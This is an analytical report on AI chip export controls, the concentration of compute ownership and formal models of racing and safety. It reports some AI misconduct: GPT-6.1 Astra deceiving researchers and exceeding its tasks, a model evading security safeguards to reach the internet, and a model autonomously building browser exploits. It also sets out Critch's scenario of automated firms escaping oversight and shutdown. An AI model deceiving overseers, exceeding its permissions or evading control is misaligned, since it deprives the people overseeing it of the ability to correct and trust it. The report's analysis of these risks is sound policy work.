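Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It gives three reasons: smuggling is widespread and profitable, developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and countries now compete over how quickly they adopt AI as well as who has the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which had fewer chips than its American competitors but released a strong model at far lower cost. Chatham House proposes additional controls, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.

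DeepSeek shows that a developer with limited chips can come close to the frontier, but it might have done better with more, so chips may still matter. Chatham House's third reason partly supports the controls, because using AI widely takes many chips. The limits on training compute that Chatham House proposes would also be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are.

Harithas accepts in the CSIS paper that China can get around the controls for now. By combining weakened Nvidia chips, smuggled ones and Huawei's own, it could assemble clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps several times that. He expects this approach to fail by about 2030, when training one frontier model may take millions of chips. In his view, the controls don't have to stop every shipment, as long as they keep China from getting enough chips in these ways to train a frontier model.

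His argument depends on training runs continuing to grow faster than China's supply of chips. Epoch AI's figures on Huawei support it so far. It could fail if American companies stopped making ever-larger training runs because the gains no longer justified the cost, or if Chinese companies learned to train one model across many separate data centers, as Harithas says some already do. Large-scale renting abroad would also undermine it, so enforcing the November rule matters more to the CSIS case than the occasional smuggling conviction.

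### Who, when and how widely

Chip controls do not at present decide who reaches the frontier. Moonshot qualifies as a frontier developer, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are not far behind, even though Chinese companies have had to work with less computing power. Harithas's forecast for 2030 may still turn out to be right.

The evidence is stronger that the controls delay developers than that they keep them from reaching the frontier. Chinese developers reach it perhaps three to nine months late, and the controls probably cause only part of that delay.

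The controls have a stronger effect on how widely a Chinese developer can deploy its models, because a developer with efficient algorithms still needs chips to serve customers. It can get around this limit by releasing a model's weights, which lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips in data centers around the world already give Chinese models a way to spread. The November rule restricts computing power sold to Chinese companies, so it appears not to stop a Brazilian or American company from offering Kimi to its own customers.

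A delay of months also does little to limit misuse once the weights are public. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, without human help, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

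## Who owns the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration matters even for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because serving one to millions of people takes data centers full of chips.

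Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the world total near 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the other companies' holdings from the same data, and the shares below are calculated from those holdings.

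| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4.7 million | about 24% |

No company publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the totals from the revenue that chip sellers report, then divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending. Google's lead seems to hold despite the uncertainty in these estimates. About 4 million of its H100-equivalents are TPUs, which it designs itself. If the figure were 3.1 million, the low end of Epoch AI's range, Google would still be ahead of Microsoft.

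It's less clear whether the five are still gaining. Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But Broadcom, Google's engineering partner, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The third-quarter shipments equaled half of all the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

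### Shares by country

The earlier country figures, 72 percent of computing power for the United States and about 10 percent for China since 2022, show where chips ended up, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these figures on customs records and adds the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to their first data center. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Yam News report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

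China's share varies a good deal with the method of counting:

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips in the country | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | about 15% |
| Electrical power of AI chips | about 11% |
| Computing power in the country | about 10% |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips, end of 2025 | just over 5% |

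China relies more on weaker chips, so it has a larger share of the chips than of the computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives the figure for electrical power from Epoch AI's data. The lowest figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese companies' share to between 8 and 9 percent. None of the five measures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

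*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 large AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, rankings and other public records. It includes a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China about 15 percent.

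The 2025 sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and it overrepresents owners who publicize their systems. Google now appears to own the most computing power but hardly publicizes its TPUs, so the study has little data on the company. Secrecy affects the Chinese numbers too. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. The estimate of the American share is probably about right, because the figures from the 2025 sample and the 2026 customs data are similar despite quite different methods.

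Pilz and colleagues also found that ownership shifted from public to private. Companies held 40 percent of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

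The largest sites have kept growing. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. By then, Colossus 2 had overtaken Amazon's New Carlisle site in electrical power, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Its chips provide as much computing power as about 1.5 million H100s, which is more than Chinese companies legally owned in total eleven months earlier.

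### Owning, renting, hosting and governing

A company that "has" a million chips may own them or rent them. A country that "has" them may host them on its territory or have legal authority over the company that owns them.

Owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but owned very few of them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million, a third of what its parent company owned. Anthropic used about 1.2 million and Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million. xAI, which owned most of its chips, used about 615,000. These are middle estimates with wide ranges, so DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

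The five developers together used about 6.1 million chips, or 31 percent of the world's total. The others are used for work such as choosing posts and advertisements, running search engine features, and serving cloud companies' many other customers. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta has signed contracts to rent from Google. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, although both develop competing models.

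AI chips in the United States usually have an American owner and user, so the host government is also the one with authority over the owner. Abroad, these roles can be split among several countries. If Microsoft owned a data center in Abu Dhabi and rented all its chips to a French developer, the developer would decide what the chips computed until the contract expired or Microsoft ended it. The United Arab Emirates could cut the power or send police to the building. The US government could give orders to Microsoft and attach conditions to the chips' export license. The chips would be listed as Emirati in customs data but as Microsoft's in ownership data.

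In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found similar mismatches across the whole industry. They divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies and territory are involved in. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies have one, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government is in control.

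### A concentration index

Antitrust authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one owner's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal owners score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares makes large owners count for much more than small ones.

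The squared shares of the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025 add up to 25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² = 1,229. The other 29 percent would add almost nothing if thousands of small owners held it, and at most 141 if no other owner is bigger than Oracle. The index is therefore between about 1,230 and 1,370, the same as for seven or eight owners of equal size. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this test the ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated.

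That result depends heavily on treating the owners as independent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own 55 percent of the world's AI computing power, so they would have a majority if they acted together. All five hyperscalers are subject to American law. If one government could direct all of them, their shares would count as a single share of 71 percent, and the index would be at least 5,041. The location figures give a similar index of at least 5,284 (72² + 10²).

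In the race to build frontier models, who uses computing power may matter more than who owns it. Measured by use, the concentration index for the five American developers that Epoch AI compared is about 2,200, close to the minimum of 2,000 for any five competitors. Adding Chinese developers would lower it somewhat. The index counts OpenAI and Anthropic as separate competitors, although each depends on computing power rented from companies that could refuse to renew a contract.

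The index also depends on the unit of computing power, and H100-equivalents ignore a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its computing power grew 2.6 times. A company whose chips have better memory and connections could therefore have a larger share of the useful work than of the rated computing power. The index also covers only what companies own today, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be for a new company to catch up, which depends on money, supply and electricity.

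### How much of the concentration the controls cause

Most organizations that lack chips face no export controls. A British university or an American national laboratory can buy advanced chips at home without a license, yet the public sector's share of AI computing power has fallen. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers in five countries from the license requirement, but the hyperscalers had built their lead before it took effect.

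Cost better explains why ownership is so concentrated. A frontier data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft's Fairwater site should cost more than $100 billion when complete. Few companies can spend on that scale. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion, Meta's $72 billion and Oracle's about $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June 2026 projection that even the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Anthropic, a smaller company, has still obtained a great deal of computing power, but mainly by renting it, which leaves ownership as concentrated as before.

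Big buyers also have an advantage with chip suppliers. By August 2024, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion. A few months later, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes in its ownership model that hyperscalers pay less per chip than Nvidia's average customer. Google and Amazon can also use their own chips, though these need the same scarce memory and packaging. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits the building of new data centers and that adding manufacturing capacity takes years. It warns that rising prices could shut out academic researchers.

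Electricity helps explain why so many of the chips are in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center investments and found that the wait for power matters more than its price. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay double the usual US power price to open a year sooner. Carnegie ranked the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest among countries.

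Licensing rules can't explain why Europe has so little AI computing power, because most of its large economies can import advanced chips freely. According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment report, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than the single cluster that Amazon was building for Anthropic.

Chip controls matter much more for China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule on H200s could permit exports of up to a million chips, enough to roughly double the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned. Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Controls on memory also limit Huawei, whose output of computing power could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

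AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power 60 percent more expensive in China. If so, removing them would raise China's share by location from 10 to 16 percent at the same spending. If the world's supply of chips is fixed and the extra six points come from American buyers, the index by country would fall from about 5,280 to 4,610. If all American owners lose share in proportion to their holdings, the index by company would fall from about 1,230 to 1,030. By this rough estimate, the controls cause an eighth to a sixth of the measured concentration.

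The answer depends on what Chinese companies would do. If they also doubled their spending, China would have 32 percent and the United States 50 percent, and the country index would drop to about 3,500. But Chinese companies are short of money, so an increase that large is unlikely soon.

The Gulf is harder to judge. The United Arab Emirates has money and can connect data centers quickly, so the license requirement may well be what limits construction there.

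### National programs

Several governments want more computing power on their own territory. *Compute Forecast* adds up plans for data centers of a gigawatt or more in six countries outside Europe, the United States and China. The table assumes a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt and compares the cost of these plans with Microsoft's capital spending in 2025, not all of which went to AI.

| Country | Announced capacity | Approximate cost | Years of Microsoft's 2025 spending |
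|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | $150 billion | 1.4 |
| India | 5 GW | $150 billion | 1.4 |
| South Korea | 4 GW | $120 billion | 1.1 |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | $108 billion | 1.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | $105 billion | 1.0 |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | $75 billion | 0.7 |

The six countries' plans would together cost about $700 billion. Companies worldwide already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. The plans are also only announcements, and very large projects often shrink or run late. The same forecast projects 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031, less than the almost 24 gigawatts in the six countries' combined plans.

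Even if governments and investors complete every project, ownership may not spread as much as the table suggests. A gigawatt of capacity in India or the Emirates changes which country hosts the chips, but if an American cloud company owns them, concentration among companies stays the same and the US government keeps its authority over the owner. An analyst quoted by Network World says that some countries, including Denmark, are looking to move work away from American providers, which requires capacity owned locally or at least by a non-American company.

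A country that wanted to keep its share of the world's AI computing power would also have to keep buying chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at the same rate, a country that owns 2 percent of it today and buys nothing more will own about 0.3 percent in two years.

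## Why fewer competitors might take more care over safety

A developer that delays a model for more safety work may lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor that doesn't. If several competitors are close behind, even a short delay can let one of them take the lead. People who want few frontier developers expect the remaining ones to feel less of this pressure and take more care. Formal models support this idea under some conditions and contradict it under others.

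### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

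The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the most and least capable teams. When μ is 5, the team gains a fifth of that difference.

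Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, so they all choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and that win is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

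*s* = μ / (*en*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80 percent. A team in a crowded race is less careful because it probably won't win, so its own carelessness will probably never hurt it.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more care.

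If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. That isn't worth doing if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the second team's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without provoking a challenge.

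The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | Capabilities that a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Its own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Its own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Its own | 3% | 1% |
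| 0.5 | 5 | Everyone's | 10% | 22% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Teams that know only their own capability are never safer than teams that know nothing. If they also learn their rivals' capabilities, the race becomes safer when enmity and μ are both low, but more dangerous when μ is high, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions.

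In the public case, two rivals can be more dangerous than five. Suppose *e* is 1. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If five teams compete and the top two have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the chance is 50 percent, and removing the other three teams would not change it. Extra teams raise the risk in the public case only because they make a close second place more likely.

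Chip controls hold back Chinese developers but leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to race one another. If the two closest competitors are both American, the controls don't widen the gap between them, which is the gap that matters most in this model.

### Luck, losers and the price of compute

In reality the better team doesn't always win, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) included luck when they modeled a race between two states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

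More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and the second effect is stronger only when small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Frontier AI may fit that description, since scaling laws let developers predict much of what a larger training run will achieve.

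Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that a bomb was possible and hurried to build one. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the hurry.

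Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the losing state's precautions affect safety too. Each state takes less care in this version because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is complete and both states' precautions count equally, safety can fall to half its level in the earlier version. This version is closer to frontier AI than a race in which only the winner is dangerous, since a developer in fifth place also trains and tests powerful models. But the model has only two states, so it can't show the effect of adding a third or a tenth.

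Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to the question of chip controls, because the developers in their model have to buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* set how productive its spending is, while α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

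A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, its safety falls by 29 percent when θ is 2 and rises by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so it isn't clear which case applies to real systems.

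Jensen and colleagues also consider developers who pay different prices for compute. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, the others can't keep up, so it can spend heavily on safety without worrying about them, and the chance of disaster falls toward zero. This result is the best formal support for giving one developer a large advantage in chips.

A smaller advantage can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, a modest discount for one developer at first makes everyone less safe, because that developer buys more performance while its competitors are still in the race. In some of the paper's examples, one developer pays half what its rival pays, and when θ is high, everyone would have been safer without the discount. Export controls may add 60 percent to the price of compute in China, which is a smaller difference than in those examples. But the controls take compute out of the race, while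 a discount adds it, and this helps if θ is high.

Giving the most responsible developer an advantage doesn't always make a disaster less likely. Jensen and colleagues found that the advantage helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals think, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the difference is small, the advantage often does harm. When "responsible" means fearing a disaster more, favoring the less careful developer is often safer, because it would drop precautions to catch up if it were behind, while the more careful one would keep most of its own.

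*Safety Not Guaranteed* models technology races between states. In the model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it catches up, which offers some reassurance about developers that fall behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model, a wider gap is more dangerous when enmity is high. Chip controls may increase both the gap and the enmity.

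All these results come from simplified models of developers. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer at selected values but did not prove that they hold in general. Developers in their model also can't enter or leave the race, so it doesn't cover a rule that forces some of them out.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a three-month lead can test a model for up to three more months and still release it first. It could use the time to find out why the model misbehaves and retrain it. If it also has more chips than its rivals, it can move some of them to safety experiments without falling behind.

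Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connects this argument to chip controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay restates a plan in which companies and democratic governments would slow AI development together. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

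The controls may add only one to five months to that lead, but Anthropic has promised to give up some of its own lead. It has delayed training its next model until at least January 2027. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). That wait is about 15 percent of a three-month lead.

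However, a US lead over China does not give any one American developer a lead over the others. If Anthropic spent three months on safety while OpenAI and Google did not, the United States might still be ahead of China, but Anthropic would have fallen behind its American competitors. A developer can safely use the national lead to spend time on safety only if its American competitors also slow down or are already well behind.

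A leader may also use its extra time to earn more money or move further ahead instead of improving safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their most hopeful result depends on developers wanting performance only in order to win. A developer that also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake may still rush, even without competitors.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's record mixed, objects that a company racing to the front to set an example leads others to race too.

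Amodei's theory of how good safety practices spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on having competitors. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If Anthropic had no serious competitors for staff, it would have less reason to adopt such practices, and fewer companies could copy them.

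A developer's gain from skimping on safety depends partly on what safety costs. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a developer would spend about $25 million to replicate the external testing done by two nonprofits, or 0.1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Laboratory staff suggested that the full cost, including delay, was closer to 1 percent. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this would mean a high μ and little pressure to skip tests. Acting on a bad test result costs much more, since the developer may have to retrain the model or abandon it.

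### Agreements among a few developers

An agreement among three developers involves three pairs that have to trust or inspect one another, while an agreement among ten involves 45. If each developer independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement (an invented figure), the chance that all of them would keep it would be 86 percent with three developers and 60 percent with ten.

Even when there are only a few companies, they still need to know what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which companies facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each company keeps going and waits for the others to give up. Three companies that hide their training runs could therefore be harder to restrain than ten that admit inspectors.

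When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of three competitors (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis) agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Agreeing in public is much easier than letting outsiders check. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's. Trent thinks the call to slow down protects the leading companies from competition. An agreement among the largest developers could both reduce risk and keep out new competitors.

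Developers that adopt common standards can also make the same mistake. The Gradient Institute warns that AI agents built alike can all fail together, and that their failure looks like agreement. Similarly, if three frontier developers relied on the same flawed test, each could take the others' good results as confirmation of its own.

Suppose each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing such a flaw. The chance that at least one notices it would be 97 percent with ten developers, but only 66 percent with three. The difference would be smaller if the ten copied each other's methods, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

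### Losing control without a takeover

A multipolar race could also end in a gradual loss of control. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's work. Automated companies make decisions and close deals faster, so their competitors have to automate too. Before long, automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mainly with one another and replace nearly all their human workers.

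The companies then abandon ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the money. Courts find little evidence of harm, because the companies sell people many goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, they are too well defended and too heavily relied on to be shut down. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

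Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until the stricter ones give in. Every version ends the same way, because competition rewards whichever company or country hands over control next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. Correcting or shutting down one AI system would not stop it, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

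One reviewer of the essay doubted that economies are this efficient. Large companies can survive for years without adopting the fastest methods, and customers may refuse to deal with machines. Other critics say that an AI manager that truly served its owners would warn them and keep looking after their interests. Critch replies that a board might tell its AI manager to consult it less often because meetings slow the company down, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same.

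Reducing the number of frontier developers might not reduce this pressure. The competitors in Critch's story are mostly companies that *use* AI, and three developers could sell the same management software to a million of them. Governments would, however, have fewer developers to regulate if they wanted to impose a limit, such as requiring a person to approve certain decisions. A chip shortage might also slow automation by limiting how many copies of a model companies can run. But if only one country had the shortage, its companies would face more pressure from automated competitors abroad.

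### What laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had had months. It also reported that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

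Companies write such policies themselves, so they can easily change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. A revision can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that developers don't always put competition ahead of safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves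 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

This decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for some companies, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions might also have failed commercially. Even so, OpenAI gave up a major product while competing with several American companies and with Chinese developers only months behind.

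Lotz reports that OpenAI also postponed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic said no security incident had prompted its decision to delay training.

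The timing fits the prediction in *Racing to Ruin* that companies facing a serious risk will stop if their rivals do. It also fits the simpler explanations that models had become more dangerous and that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. Both companies admit that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. In a report that Fudan University summarizes, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

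Amodei now wants legislation that would require testing and set speed limits for frontier developers. If governments could enforce such rules, a company would gain less by skimping on safety, no matter how many competitors it had.

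## Whether a lead in computing power becomes a lasting decisive advantage

A developer with far more chips than its rivals can use its lead to take more care, make money or dominate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the last possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which means its rivals could not stop it even by acting together.

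Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI took three months to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a project with a six-month lead would finish that transition before the second project began it. If the transition took twenty years, several projects would go through it at the same time, copying one another's ideas and hiring one another's staff, and none would get very far ahead.

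For a lead in chips to become decisive, the extra chips have to produce better or more numerous AI systems. Those systems have to speed up research enough to keep rivals from catching up. The resulting technology then has to give its owner economic or military superiority that the rest of the world can't undo.

### How long a rival takes to catch up

More chips give a country better AI only if making models larger keeps improving them and one project can gather enough of the chips. CSIS argues that a country's total number of chips is not decisive, because a single Chinese laboratory with enough chips for a frontier training run could match an American one, much as a country can deter a nuclear attack with fewer warheads than its enemy.

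A developer's effective compute is the computing power it uses in training multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the leader has *k* times as much effective compute as a rival, and the rival's grows by a factor of *g* each year, the rival needs ln *k* / ln *g* years to reach the leader's present level.

With a fivefold lead, that takes about 8 months if *g* is 10 and 14 months if *g* is 4. Chip controls can raise *k* by leaving the rival with fewer chips, and lower *g* by slowing the growth of its chip supply. A rival whose chips double each year while its algorithms become five times as efficient has a *g* of 10. If controls stopped its chip supply from growing, *g* would fall to 5 and the wait would rise from 8 months to 12.

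The leader also keeps adding computing power. If both sides' computing power grows tenfold a year, the rival stays eight months behind indefinitely. That would be a commercial advantage, but it would hardly let one country dominate the world unless the lead grew or a few months came to matter much more than they do now.

AI that speeds up AI research could have both effects. Suppose the leader's research becomes twice as fast, so that its effective compute grows a hundredfold in a year instead of tenfold, while the rival's still grows tenfold. After a year, the fivefold lead has become fiftyfold, and the rival needs another 20 months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

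The rival may get the same research tools later and speed up in turn. If it retraces the leader's path exactly three months behind, which is about the present lag of the best Chinese open-weight model, the lag never grows. But the difference in capability does, because the leader covers more ground in three months:

| Leader's yearly growth in effective compute | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
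|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 10 times |

Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't need a long lead. It needs a period of very fast progress while the lead lasts.

### When faster research feeds on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider whether better software alone could keep speeding up research once AI systems do all of it. They say this depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, because in that case the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve.

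Suppose *r* is 1.2. Doubling the total research effort makes the software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.3 times as much research. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only 2 ÷ 2.3, or 87 percent, as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

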